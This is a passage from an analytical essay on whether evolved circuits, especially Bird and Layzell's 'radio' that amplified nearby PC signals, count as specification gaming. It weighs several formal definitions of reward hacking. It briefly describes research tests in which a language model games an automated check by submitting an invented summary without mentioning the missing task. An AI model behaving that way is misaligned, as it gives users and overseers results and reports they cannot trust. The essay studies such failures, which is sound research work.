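Bird and Layzell do not give a unit for the amplitude $a$, but volts fit their results better than millivolts. If $a$ were in millivolts, the two oscillators in the table would score above 100 and the received signal only about 33. That would make it hard to explain their report that circuits with outputs of a few tens of millivolts reached high fitness.

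If the score counts amplitude in volts, amplitude matters most at the beginning. The converter needed a signal of more than 10 millivolts to give a frequency reading, so a circuit with a weaker signal could improve its score only by increasing its amplitude. Above 10 millivolts, the frequency bonus matters more. Raising the amplitude from 30 to 100 millivolts adds just 0.07 to the score, while getting the frequency right can add almost 3.

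Judging from these numbers, a population could also get stuck. If it contained the amplifier in the second row of the table and a mutation then produced a genuine, steady 100-millivolt oscillator, the oscillator would immediately have to be within about 7% of the target frequency to score more than 2.88. An oscillator further off would rank below the amplifier, although it would be much closer to what Layzell wanted. Selection could easily discard it before further mutations corrected its frequency.

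### Ten working oscillators

Layzell ran the experiment 20 times. Ten runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies.

Most popular versions of the story omit these ten successes, which can make it sound as though the algorithm could not build an oscillator. It succeeded half the time, even though it had no capacitors and the fitness function gave extra points for noise.

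It is still unclear how the self-oscillating circuits keep time. Bird and Layzell probed a typical one with an oscilloscope and found that it did not use the method of Thompson's simulated oscillator, which got its slow rhythm from two fast ones. A simulation of the circuits did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell thought the programmable switches almost certainly played an important part.

The switches were the only part of the board that Layzell could not examine properly, because he could measure the voltage on either side of a switch but not inside the integrated circuit that contained it. To deal with this, he had proposed in 1998 to set up the same circuit through different switches, or rebuild it with ordinary resistors in place of the switches, and see whether its behaviour changed. Bird and Layzell do not report the result of any such test on the oscillators.

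### High scores without stable oscillation

Some other circuits achieved high fitness, but the experimenters saw on an oscilloscope that they were not oscillating stably. Their signals had amplitudes of about 10 to 50 millivolts and rapidly fluctuating frequencies. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution had taken advantage of the reward for amplifiers, and wrote that some of these circuits seemed to have amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. They do not say how many circuits did this, or whether any came from the ten runs that produced no successful oscillator.

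The weak signals could still score highly because amplitude counted for little once a signal had passed the converter's 10-millivolt threshold. The fluctuating frequency is more puzzling, since the factor $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ should have lowered the scores. According to Bird and Layzell, the signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period. A 25 kHz signal goes through only 50 cycles in that time, and a frequency that wanders visibly on an oscilloscope over a tenth of a second might barely change during the test.

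The measuring equipment may also have hidden some of the faster fluctuations. A frequency-to-voltage converter responds to an average of recent cycles, and the experimenters allowed theirs 5 milliseconds to settle. If it took close to that long to respond to a change, the 20 readings were not independent and would have tended to be similar even when the signal was unsteady.

Luck is another possibility. In the inverter experiment, Layzell saw circuits that scored too well for noise to explain, but did badly when the computer retested them in the next generation. A circuit that depended on stray signals would be especially likely to score inconsistently, because the signals might be steady during one test and not during the next.

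A longer test would have made unsteady signals easier to detect but slowed the search. Setting the switches, waiting and measuring took about 8 milliseconds per circuit, compared with five seconds for Thompson. With a population of 50, the size Layzell used for inverters, 4,000 generations would require less than half an hour of testing. A one-second test would increase this to more than two days, which would still have been practical, given that Thompson's experiment took two to three weeks.

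### The evidence for radio reception

To pick up a radio signal, a circuit needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, meaning that its input must draw hardly any current. Stray capacitance explains the second requirement. A capacitance $C$ impedes a signal of frequency $f$ by

$$\frac{1}{2\pi fC}\ \text{ohms.}$$

Suppose a stray capacitance of one picofarad links a source of interference to a circuit's input. At 25 kHz, the capacitance has an impedance of about 6.4 million ohms. Only about 0.16% of the source's voltage would appear at an input with an impedance of 10,000 ohms, but nearly all of it would appear at one with an impedance of 100 million ohms.

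Bird and Layzell found both requirements on the motherboard. The aerial was the printed tracks, the thin copper strips that wire a circuit board. These tracks led to an open programmable switch. An open switch ideally conducts nothing, but a real one has a finite impedance, in this case at least 100 million ohms. In effect, the circuit used a connection that was supposed to be off as its input.

The experimenters confirmed the high impedance when they put a hand near the board. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose as the hand approached and stayed high for as long as the person remained there. It fell if the person was earthed. This suggests that the circuits were responding to the electrical state of the person's body, since earthing doesn't change the temperature or position of the hand. Bird and Layzell compared the effect to an electrometer, an instrument that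 measures voltage while drawing almost no current.

The hand test is good evidence that these circuits could detect electric fields around the board, but it does not show that signals from computers produced the high scores. Bird and Layzell observed the effect in "many of the non-oscillating circuits", without saying whether these included every radio circuit. When describing the results, they write that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals, but in the abstract they state as fact that a network of transistors sensed and used the radio waves from nearby PCs.

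The paper does not describe the obvious test, which would be to switch off or move the nearby computers and see whether the signal disappeared. Nor does it compare the frequency of the circuit's output with that of a signal measured near a PC. The motherboard was connected to a PC through an interface card, so some interference could have arrived along a wire instead of through the air. Graham-Rowe reports that Layzell and Bird identified a long track as the antenna only after "exhaustive testing", so they may have had more evidence than they published. Reception is probably the right explanation, but the published evidence for the aerial and the sensitive input is stronger than the evidence for the source of the signal.

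"Radio" is a loose name for the result. A radio wave at 25 kHz is 12 kilometres long, so a track on a circuit board would be far too short for a conventional aerial. If the received signal was anywhere near the target frequency, the track was probably acting more like one plate of a capacitor, with the source of the interference as the other plate. An ordinary receiver also selects one station and extracts the sound or data that the wave carries. Bird and Layzell describe neither step, only the amplification of an existing signal. They put "radio" in inverted commas in their abstract, though not in their title.

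Bird told Graham-Rowe that the radio circuits probably began with "one sudden key mutation" that let in the radio frequencies. This is easy to believe, because a single switch on the board can connect a transistor to a new stretch of copper. Any later mutation that strengthened the signal would then have raised the score a little further.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Bird and Layzell published their paper in the proceedings of a conference in Honolulu in May 2002. Graham-Rowe's New Scientist story followed at the end of August, and he described the output differently. He wrote that the circuit was not an oscillator "despite producing an oscillating signal", and that it relayed oscillations from elsewhere. He did not mention that the signal was weak or that its frequency fluctuated, so a reader would naturally assume it was the one the experimenters had wanted.

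His description is loosely true. A signal picked up from a computer may well oscillate, and the radio circuits' output must have been reasonably close to 25 kHz during the test to score well. But the task was to oscillate at a chosen frequency, and the oscilloscope showed that these circuits did not do so stably. Graham-Rowe also reported that the researchers were still mystified about why the winner was a radio. Their paper, however, attributes this to the fitness function, which rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise.

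The New Scientist version spread quickly. By 3 September, the jmason.ie blog post *Evolving circuits* (2002) had quoted the sentence about the oscillating signal, which its author had found through BoingBoing. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Sam Williams mentioned that a few circuits had produced a steady output at a steady frequency, but he then wrote that one circuit "took a strange path to get there", which implies that the radio had reached the same result. He also described several radio circuits as one.

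How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* likewise presents the radio as another way to get the oscillating signal that the software was selecting for. It correctly identifies the board's own tracks as the antenna and notes that Nick Bostrom alludes to the case in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the risks of advanced AI. ScienceBlog's *Sine o' the times* wrongly places the part that the transistors used on "a nearby circuit board"; the tracks were on the same motherboard as the switches.

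*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, appeared in the art journal Leonardo in 2003 with an error that implied the researchers had designed the radio receiver. The printed sentence about the aerial and the high input impedance read, "We achieved this to create the evolved radio". The journal later published a correction that replaced the phrase with "The circuits achieved this" and attributed the error to late editorial changes.

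Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* attributes the experiment to a team from Duke University, perhaps because a copy of the paper is on a Duke web page. It describes the output more accurately than New Scientist does, saying that many of the circuits "oscillated poorly" while amplifying ambient noise. One reader called this classic specification gaming, wrongly saying that the experimenters had rewarded frequency but not its consistency. They rewarded consistency through the ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$, but measured it for only 2 milliseconds at a time.

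## Whether the circuit did the task or only scored well

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. A circuit that satisfies the specification and achieves the outcome is a success, and one that does neither is an ordinary failure.

Their main example is the Lego-stacking robot arm. Its designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, but they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over. Because the specification was a height and the intended outcome was a stack, it is easy to see that the arm achieved only the height.

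The Sussex experiments are harder to classify. If "the literal specification" means the stated task, the radio circuits were not gaming it, because they did not oscillate stably and so failed the task. They can count as gaming only if the specification is the fitness function and the intended outcome is the stated task. This is also the more natural reading, since the algorithm receives only the score. But a score has no pass mark, so "satisfies" has to mean something like "scores highly".

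### The two entries on the list

Thompson's final circuit did what he asked, which was to change its output "as soon as one of the frequencies is present". It cannot respond until the first pulse has ended, which takes half a millisecond for the slow tone, but some delay is unavoidable because no circuit could recognise a long pulse before a short one would have finished.

The circuit also served its purpose, at least as a demonstration. Thompson did not mean the task as "an application in itself". He imagined a circuit that could recover binary data sent down a telephone line as two different frequencies, but he did not claim to have built it.

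The circuit therefore does not meet the second condition for specification gaming, so the "Logic gate" entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* does not fit the definition that accompanies the list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes that the list credits for many of its entries, is more careful. It calls the working discriminator "a hoped-for result" and describes the way the circuit was built as the surprise.

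Two other entries fit the list as poorly as "Logic gate" does. In one, a robot arm with a deliberately disabled gripper hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. In the other, a simulated agent that could redesign its own body grew extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward. Both succeeded by odd means. Someone could defend including them by saying that the designers had wanted a particular method, such as walking. The same defence of "Logic gate" would be that Thompson had wanted a circuit that behaved digitally inside. But anyone who argued this would be objecting that the circuit broke a design convention, while accepting that it told the tones apart.

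The "Oscillator" entry does fit. Bird and Layzell judged success by a separate test of frequency and amplitude, not by the score. Even the strongest radio circuits had only half the required amplitude, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. An engineer who saw their output on an oscilloscope would have rejected them without knowing where the signal came from, although the entry's wording, that the algorithm "instead makes a radio", suggests that being a radio was the problem.

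### A loophole that Thompson closed

Thompson's experiment did contain a case of specification gaming, in which circuits connected the input straight to the output. This case came before the final run and is not on the list.

Such a circuit cannot tell the tones apart, but the integrator's small error gave it about a third of one percent of a perfect score while the two constants in the fitness function were equal.

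That small score equals the score for a real gap of about 16 millivolts between the two average voltages. A circuit that put out 10 millivolts more for one tone than for the other would have made a start on the task but would have ranked below a piece of wire. The search stayed stuck on the copying circuits until Thompson adjusted the constants.

The copying circuits are a much clearer case than the circuit with the disconnected cell. They did none of the task, and their score came from a specific fault in the measurement, which Thompson corrected.

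With the corrected constants, a circuit that puts out a steady 5 volts for both tones earns about 0.7% of a perfect score, roughly twice what the copying circuits had earned before. The search's best starting circuit had a steady output, but within 220 generations the leading circuit was doing something else. So whether an unearned score traps a search depends on more than its size. It also depends on whether small changes to the circuit lead to something better. A plain wire may be a bad starting point because most mutations either have no effect on it or break it.

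### Rewards for partial progress

Krakovna and colleagues list badly designed shaping rewards among the causes of specification gaming. A shaping reward gives credit for progress towards a goal that is too hard to reach by chance. Layzell's reward for amplitude was a shaping reward, and so was the reward for hitting targets along the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program steering the boat learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

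There is a known way to make shaping safe for a program that moves through a series of states. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives the formula. The designer chooses a function $\phi$ that measures how promising each state is, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a factor, usually just below 1, that discounts later rewards. A program that makes progress gains by it, but it has to pay the gain back if it loses the ground again. A boat going round in circles would earn nothing overall, and the best strategy would be the same as without the shaping.

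Layzell's circuits each got a single score that included amplitude, rather than moving through a series of states, so the credit for amplitude was never cancelled later. But while the wrong behaviour got the highest score in the boat race, a strong, steady 25 kHz oscillator would have outscored every radio circuit that Bird and Layzell describe. The radio circuits were a point where the search could stop before reaching the best score, as the copying circuits had been in Thompson's experiment. Skalse and colleagues point out that many well-known examples also fall short of the best possible score.

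The distinction matters in practice because a more powerful search would probably have helped Layzell, half of whose runs found real oscillators even without one, but would only have made the boat better at circling.

### Formal definitions

Skalse and colleagues put the idea into mathematics. They take two reward functions, one for the real goal and one for its stand-in, and compare them over a set of policies. A policy is a rule of behaviour, and here a candidate circuit can play that part. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be what policy $\pi$ earns under the stand-in and $J_2(\pi)$ what it earns under the real goal. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

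$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In words, a switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the real result worse. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

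Both Sussex scores were hackable. Layzell's formula could rank an amplified outside signal above a genuine oscillator at half the target frequency. With equal constants, Thompson's formula ranked a wire above a weak discriminator, and even after the correction a steady 5 volts could outrank a very weak one. But nearly every score is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, two reward functions can avoid hackability only if one is constant or both rank all the policies alike. Hackability is also a property of the scoring formula, not the circuit, so a hackable formula can still produce a good circuit, as Thompson's did.

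Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too strict to be useful. They argue that a definition should cover only stand-ins that were reasonable to begin with, and that it should set a level below which the real result counts as bad. They get both from a base policy, meaning some ordinary behaviour to compare with. A stand-in is reasonable if it correlates with the real goal under the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable stand-in for good traffic flow, for example, because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Hacking occurs if optimising the stand-in produces a policy $\pi$ with

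$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward. The definition has caught on to some extent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both work with it.

By this definition, the radio circuits are not reward hacking unless one takes a working oscillator as the base. The obvious base is the random population from which the search starts, and hardly any random network of ten transistors oscillates. If the true reward measures oscillation, it is zero for almost all of them. The score then has almost nothing to correlate with, and the radio circuits are no worse than the circuits the search began with. The definition suits a language model that writes sensibly until further training turns its answers into nonsense, but it doesn't suit this search as well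 because random circuits have no good behaviour to lose.

Two other recent definitions need no base policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as occurring when the stand-in greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some state. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), writing about language models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, say an action has gamed its specification if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Their test is whether the action was intended, rather than whether the intended outcome was achieved, which is the test Krakovna and colleagues use.

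| Definition | Tone discriminator | Copying circuits, equal constants | Radio circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues: specification satisfied, outcome not achieved | No | Yes, if beating the rest counts as satisfying it | Yes |
| Laidlaw and colleagues: true reward below the base | No | No, with random circuits as the base | No, with random circuits as the base |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*: true reward greatly overestimated | No | No, the overestimate is tiny | Yes |
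| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues: unintended and high-scoring | Only if "unintended" includes "unforeseen" | Unintended, but the score is low | Yes |

The copying circuits are a problfor three of the four definitions, although they are the clearest case in either experiment of a score going wrong. Their unearned score was tiny, but it still stopped the search, because when a search ranks candidates against each other, a circuit can stop it just by scoring higher than its rivals.

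The last definition is also the only one that might cover the tone discriminator, because "unintended" is ambiguous. Thompson did not foresee how the circuit would work, but he had designed the experiment to allow methods he could not foresee.

### Poor signals that pass the test

The radio circuits passed partly because Layzell's test lasted only 2 milliseconds, too short for an unstable frequency to drift far. A more recent experiment shows that a long test can also miss a poor signal.

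Research like Thompson's stalled after Xilinx discontinued his type of chip, because other manufacturers kept the format of their configuration bits secret. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, took it up again on a modern chip whose format other people had worked out by reverse engineering. One of their aims was to repeat an early experiment of Thompson's by evolving an oscillator with a set frequency. They used 96 logic blocks and no clock. A small separate processor counted a pulse each time the output voltage rose through 2 volts, and it kept counting for one second. For a target frequency $f$ and a count of $n$, the score was

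$$\frac{1}{|f-n|}.$$

The best score climbed slowly for 70 generations to a quarter of its maximum, which by this formula means the count was four pulses off. Five generations later it had reached the maximum. Whitley and colleagues then looked at the winning circuit on an oscilloscope. Its voltage stayed high most of the time and dipped at irregular intervals, and the processor had counted each recovery from a dip as a pulse. When they measured the frequency over time, it missed the target by as much as 100 Hz in either direction. If the target was 1 kHz, as their comparison with Thompson's "millisecond oscillator" suggests, the error was up to 10%.

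They offer several possible explanations, including that a single second is too short to enforce a stable rhythm. A longer count would probably have steadied the average, but it would not have made the pulses regular, because a count of any length does not depend on their spacing. A thousand pulses crowded into the first tenth of a second give the same count as a thousand evenly spaced ones. To reward regularity, the test would have to measure the gaps between pulses.

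Luck may have played a part too. If a circuit's count is equally likely to be any whole number within 100 of the target, it will be within one pulse of the target about 1.5% of the time. In a population of fifty such circuits, at least one will come that close in slightly more than half of all generations. A top score from one noisy measurement is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has found the frequency.

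Layzell's test used a 2-millisecond window, which is short enough for a drifting signal to look steady. This test used a one-second count, so irregular pulses could still average out to the right total. Layzell's ratio of lowest to highest frequency would probably have given the irregular pulses a lower score, and a full second of observation would probably have exposed the radio circuits.

Whitley and colleagues first ran a simpler experiment, in which the task was to maximise the amplitude of the output. The score was the average change in voltage from one sample to the next. This measures amplitude only for signals that change about as fast as the sampling. A full-height wave that takes a hundred samples to complete rises or falls by a fiftieth of its height per sample. A ripple one-twentieth as tall that reversed at every sample would score higher.

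### Where the signal comes from

Better measurements of the output can solve all of these problems, but they can't show what produced the output. The score is some function $F(v)$ of the output voltage $v(t)$ during a test. If one circuit generates a wave and another picks up an identical wave and passes it on, $v$ is the same for both, so they get the same score whatever $F$ is.

A longer test or a higher amplitude threshold would have eliminated Layzell's radio circuits, because their signals were weak and unsteady, but not a better receiver near a steadier source. To eliminate that kind of circuit too, he would have had to change the test conditions, for example by switching off the computers, enclosing the board in a metal box or testing each circuit in several rooms.

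Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They divide their cases into flawed objectives and weaknesses in the environment, and they put the radio in the second group. They admit that this division is loose. In one of their examples, programs playing StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which they controlled their troops, and the game's own, fairly competent AI then took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary rules. They say it would have counted as a flawed objective if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

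By that standard the radio belongs in both categories, since a longer test would fix the objective and a metal box would fix the environment. They mention both faults in their own account. They also call the score "near-perfect", which may overstate it, because Bird and Layzell write only that some circuits "achieved high fitness".

Thompson's score also did not measure whether the circuit's timing came from logic, stray capacitance or something else. The score still matched the stated task, which was to tell two tones apart by any means. An unknown cause would matter only if the task restricted what the cause could be, so the next question is whether Layzell's task did.

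### Whether an oscillator must make its own signal

Layzell's stated task doesn't specify the source of the signal, so whether the circuit did the task depends on what "oscillator" means. Dharna and colleagues explain it to lay readers as a part that takes in power and puts out a rhythmic wave. This informal description matches ordinary usage in electronics, where an oscillator starts and sustains its own wave, while a circuit that strengthens an incoming wave is an amplifier, however regular the wave. Skalse and colleagues assume the same meaning when they write that the evolved circuit picked up signals from the oscillators of nearby computers "instead of building its own".

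Outside influence alone does not disqualify a circuit. Engineers often synchronise an oscillator with an external signal, and it remains an oscillator because it keeps running when the signal stops, perhaps at a slightly different frequency. Whether a circuit qualifies depends on what would happen to its output if the outside signal disappeared.

The reason for the experiment supports this reading. Bird and Layzell wanted precise timing without capacitors. A receiver still depends on timing components, because it gets its timing from an oscillator in a computer, and that oscillator contains them.

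If this is right, even a flawless relay would have failed the stated task, although it could have scored well on the fitness function and passed the success test of 1% and 100 millivolts. The real radio circuits failed either way, because their quality was too poor.

### Redescribing the intended outcome

Whether a circuit did its task or only scored well can depend on how we describe the intended outcome. If Thompson wanted a part for telephone equipment, a circuit whose cut-off frequency changes with temperature falls short. If Layzell wanted to learn how hardware evolution works, the radio circuits were among his best results. Krakovna and colleagues allow for something like the second description when they remark that specification gaming is a good sign for people developing learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to achieve the objective it is given.

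The objection has some force against judging a circuit by the purpose of the experiment, which can be vague and can change. It has much less force against judging it by the stated task. Thompson wrote down the voltages he wanted, and Bird and Layzell gave figures for frequency and amplitude, so a reader can use these without guessing what the experimenters wanted.

Freely redescribing the intended outcome would also mean that no published case ever counts as gaming. If the radio circuits succeeded because the experimenters learned something from them, then so did the boat in the lagoon, because its designers learned enough to write an article about it. But almost every prototype would count as gaming if the intended outcome included every use that anyone might later want.

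A more serious worry is that Bird and Layzell published their success test after they knew the results, so in principle they could have chosen the test to fit them. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* makes the related point that the literature mostly consists of shortcuts that people discovered first and classified later. It instead builds an environment with a known gap between the score and the goal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do the same with language models. In one of their tests, a model has to summarise an article, but the file that should contain the task is empty. An invented summary passes the automatic check, which requires only an answer in the right format. The researchers count it as gaming if the model submits one without mentioning that the task was missing.

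There is some similar evidence for the oscillator experiment. The fitness function gave no frequency bonus below 60 Hz, so mains hum, a 50 Hz signal that circuits pick up from outside, could not earn it. Layzell had therefore decided before the runs that at least one sort of received signal should not count as oscillation. He excluded the one he had thought of, but the formula still gave full credit for a received signal at 25 kHz.

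## Whether a rule or a design model was broken

Thompson's circuit did its job, so any objection must be to how it worked. Under the second criterion, which generalises that objection, a solution is an exploit if it works only through behaviour outside the system's design model. A design model is the simplified description engineers use to predict what a system will do. For a logic chip, it is the digital abstraction.

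### Bugs and omitted physics

A bug is a place where an implementation departs from its specification. The aircraft simulator that recorded enormous forces as zero had a bug, because its programmers meant it to calculate those forces and it didn't. A circuit diagram that leaves out stray capacitance doesn't have a bug, because engineers leave it out deliberately. The diagram is easier to use without it, and its predictions hold as long as the engineers keep capacitance from affecting the result.

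A programmer can fix an overflow so that the simulator works as intended, but two neighbouring wires on a chip will always form a capacitor. An engineer can only switch to a more detailed model, or design the circuit so that the simple model stays accurate.

The two kinds of gap also cause opposite errors. The landing program got a perfect score in the simulator but would presumably have wrecked a real aircraft, whereas the tone discriminator works on a real chip but not in simulation. Both fit Krakovna and colleagues' idea of a failure of abstraction, since the model doesn't match the world in either case. But someone who wants a physical device has no use for a design that works only in the model, and might be satisfied with one that works only in the world.

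### The rules that keep a chip digital

Before the tone experiment, Thompson and colleagues pointed out that a simplified model constrains the designer, who must keep whatever the model leaves out from influencing the result. For example, a transistor in a logic gate is briefly between on and off whenever it switches. The digital model ignores that moment, so the designer must make sure that nothing depends on it.

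Feedback makes this difficult. If a gate's output can loop back to its own input, the input may change before the gate has settled at 0 or 1. The basic rule of digital design is that feedback may act only at discrete instants, far enough apart for every gate to settle in between. In a synchronous design, a clock sets these instants, and memory elements called flip-flops hold back the signal in each loop until the next tick. For example, if a signal needs 50 nanoseconds to pass through ten cells and settle, the clock can tick at most 20 million times a second. Asynchronous designs have no common clock, but neighbouring parts still coordinate before they pass a signal on.

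The tone discriminator has loops with neither kind of control. While its input is low, signals can travel around parts A and B at any time. These parts satisfy the digital rules only while the input is high, which is, oddly, when the circuit registers the pulse's length.

The unknown quantity that changes during a pulse probably also changes in conventional designs on the same type of chip. There it would make no difference, because the gates have time to settle to the same 0s and 1s despite small initial differences. In Thompson's circuit, the loops begin to oscillate as soon as the pulse ends, and a small difference in their starting condition determines which oscillation follows. Breaking the rule therefore allowed an existing unmodelled effect to influence the output.

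Thompson had lifted the rule on purpose, as he had in earlier work. Thompson and colleagues describe an earlier controller for Mr Chips, a wheeled robot that had to keep away from walls. They let the rule itself evolve. For each signal, one bit of the string determined whether the signal waited for the clock or passed straight through, and other bits set the clock's speed. One successful controller had a 9 Hz clock that timed both motor outputs, while both sonar signals passed straight through. In the tone experiment, Thompson supplied no clock at all.

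Thompson's reason was that the rules exist to help people predict what a circuit will do. He explains that to design an unconstrained circuit on paper, a designer would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing the circuit into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other. An evolutionary algorithm that measures real circuits doesn't have to predict anything, so it can do without the restrictions. Thompson did not want to use the chip merely as "a fast implementation of an idealised simulation or designer's model".

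The discriminator therefore broke a rule of digital design but no rule of the experiment. The digital design rule did not apply to Layzell's transistor circuits, because they contained no logic gates.

### Unmodelled by whom

Xilinx, the chip's manufacturer, intended its customers to treat the cells as logic gates. Its own engineers must have used more detailed models of the transistors to design the chip, so even within the company, whether a design model was broken depends on which model one means. Unclocked loops were safe to try because they could not damage the chip, but this did not guarantee how they would behave.

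In the paper that describes Mr Chips, Thompson and his colleagues predicted that evolution on real hardware might use time delays, parasitic capacitance, metastability and cross-talk, the unwanted influence of one wire on another. They did not predict the discriminator's mechanism, and Thompson and Layzell later ruled out metastability. But the experimenters had run the experiment to see what such effects could do, so it would be misleading to say that the circuit escaped their model.

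Layzell both built the motherboard and experimented with it, and he knew that its switches affected the circuits' behaviour. The radio circuits used the switches in a way he presumably did not foresee, but the physics was ordinary. Any electronics textbook explains how a very sensitive input can pick up a nearby signal. A model of the board alone would have lacked an object, the computer across the room, rather than a physical effect.

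### What the simulations missed

The third possibility is that the model is a simulator's, and the evidence here is more concrete because Thompson and Layzell tried to reproduce the discriminator away from its chip. They first simulated it digitally in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulation program, with many different values for the delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit never distinguished the pulses. It did settle within a few tens of nanoseconds at the start of a pulse, which matched their measurements, so the simulation got the logic right and only the timing wrong.

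Thompson and Layzell then built the circuit from separate chips. The gates on the Xilinx chip consist of multiplexers, switches that pass on one of several inputs. They used multiplexer chips made with the same general technology and matched the relative delays between them, but this version also failed.

The rebuilt circuit's failure is more informative than the simulation's. A simulation can fail because it leaves out physics, but the rebuilt circuit used separate chips of real silicon, which had their own stray capacitances. The discriminator evidently depends on something more specific than real transistors in the right arrangement.

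The self-oscillating circuits also failed in simulation, even though Bird and Layzell report including all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the physical circuits.

But a failed simulation doesn't prove that some important effect was missing. Layzell had warned in 1998 that programs such as SPICE, on which PSPICE is based, assume conventional uses of transistors, for which their equations are most accurate. Evolved circuits often use transistors in other ways. A transistor circuit also has to reach a suitable operating point before it can oscillate, so a modest error in an effect that the program did include might have kept the simulated circuit from oscillating.

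### The argument from the self-oscillating circuits

Ten of Layzell's twenty runs produced real oscillators, and these are awkward for the second criterion. The argument runs as follows:

1. If relying on physics that a design model omits makes a circuit an exploit, it does so for every circuit that relies on such physics.
2. The self-oscillating circuits relied on physics that their simulation omitted.
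3. The self-oscillating circuits are not exploits.
4. So relying on omitted physics is not enough to make a circuit an exploit, and it cannot by itself be what condemns the radio circuits.

The second premise is the least secure, for the reasons just given. It could be weakened to say that the circuits behaved in a way the simulation failed to capture, either because it left out an effect or because it calculated one badly. The argument would still hold, because in both cases the circuits worked only through behaviour outside the model. It would also hold if this were true of only one of the ten circuits.

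The third premise rests on common agreement. Bird and Layzell presented these circuits as successes, and the entry in Krakovna's list contains no objection to them. The tone discriminator could not replace them in the argument, because people disagree about whether it is an exploit.

A strict defender of the criterion could reject the third premise and call the ten oscillators exploits as well. That is consistent, but the word "exploit" would then be of little use, because it would apply to circuits that an engineer would be pleased to have, and the defender would need another word for what is wrong with the radio circuits.

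Departing from design convention is also different from relying on physics missing from the design model, since a circuit evolved entirely in simulation can only do the first. Layzell gives the example of a filter, evolved by John Koza's group, that divides an audio signal between two loudspeakers. Engineers normally design the two halves independently, but Koza's circuit had many connections between them. Another example is Thompson's simulated slow oscillator, whose target was a 1 kHz square wave. It was producing spikes at 4 kHz when he and his colleagues stopped the run, and its score was still rising.

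| Circuit | Departure from convention | Behaviour that a simulation missed | Did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's loudspeaker filter | Two halves interconnected | No, evolved in simulation | Yes |
| Thompson's slow oscillator | Feedback without a clock | No, evolved in simulation | Partly |
| Tone discriminator | Feedback without a clock | Yes | Yes |
| Self-oscillating circuits | No capacitors for timing | Yes | Yes |
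| Radio circuits | Open switch used as an input | Not known, no simulation reported | No |

The two types of circuit that simulations failed to reproduce both did their tasks. The radio circuits did not do theirs, and nobody has shown that they would have been hard to simulate if the simulator had included the outside signal.

### Weird machines and Rowhammer

In computer security, leaving the intended model is a standard part of an exploit, so the same might hold for circuits. Security researchers call the unintended computer inside a program a weird machine. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, an attacker finds this machine within the target and programs it with carefully chosen inputs.

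Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), turns this into a definition. He starts from the machine that the programmer intended, described as a set of states and the permitted moves between them. The program is an attempt to imitate that machine on a real computer. The computer's possible states $Q$ then fall into three groups:

$$Q = Q_{\text{sane}} \cup Q_{\text{trans}} \cup Q_{\text{weird}}.$$

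A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs partway through an intended move and always leads to the proper result, whatever input arrives in the meantime. Every other state is weird, meaning it has no counterpart in the intended machine.

The digital abstraction works in much the same way. A gate's voltage passes through intermediate values when it switches, and the design rules ensure that those values are brief. In the discriminator, the same set of 0s and 1s can lead to either output after a pulse, depending on a physical quantity that isn't in the logic diagram. If the digital abstraction is the intended machine, the circuit clearly operates outside it.

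But Dullien does not count that as exploitation. His definition also requires the attacker to violate a security property, a statement about the intended machine's behaviour that belongs to its specification. His example is a small server that stores secrets, each under a password. The property is that an attacker can do no better than guess. With 32-bit passwords and $n$ interactions, this means

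$$P(\text{attacker obtains the secret}) \le \frac{n}{2^{32}}.$$

A million interactions would give a chance of about 0.02%. Dullien compares two versions of the server under an attacker who can flip one chosen bit of its working memory. The attacker can extract the secret from the version that uses linked lists. The other version uses a plain table. A flipped bit can put it into a weird state too, such as having two entries under the same password, but Dullien proves that the attacker gains no significant advantage. So by his definition, a program can leave its intended machine without anyone exploiting it.

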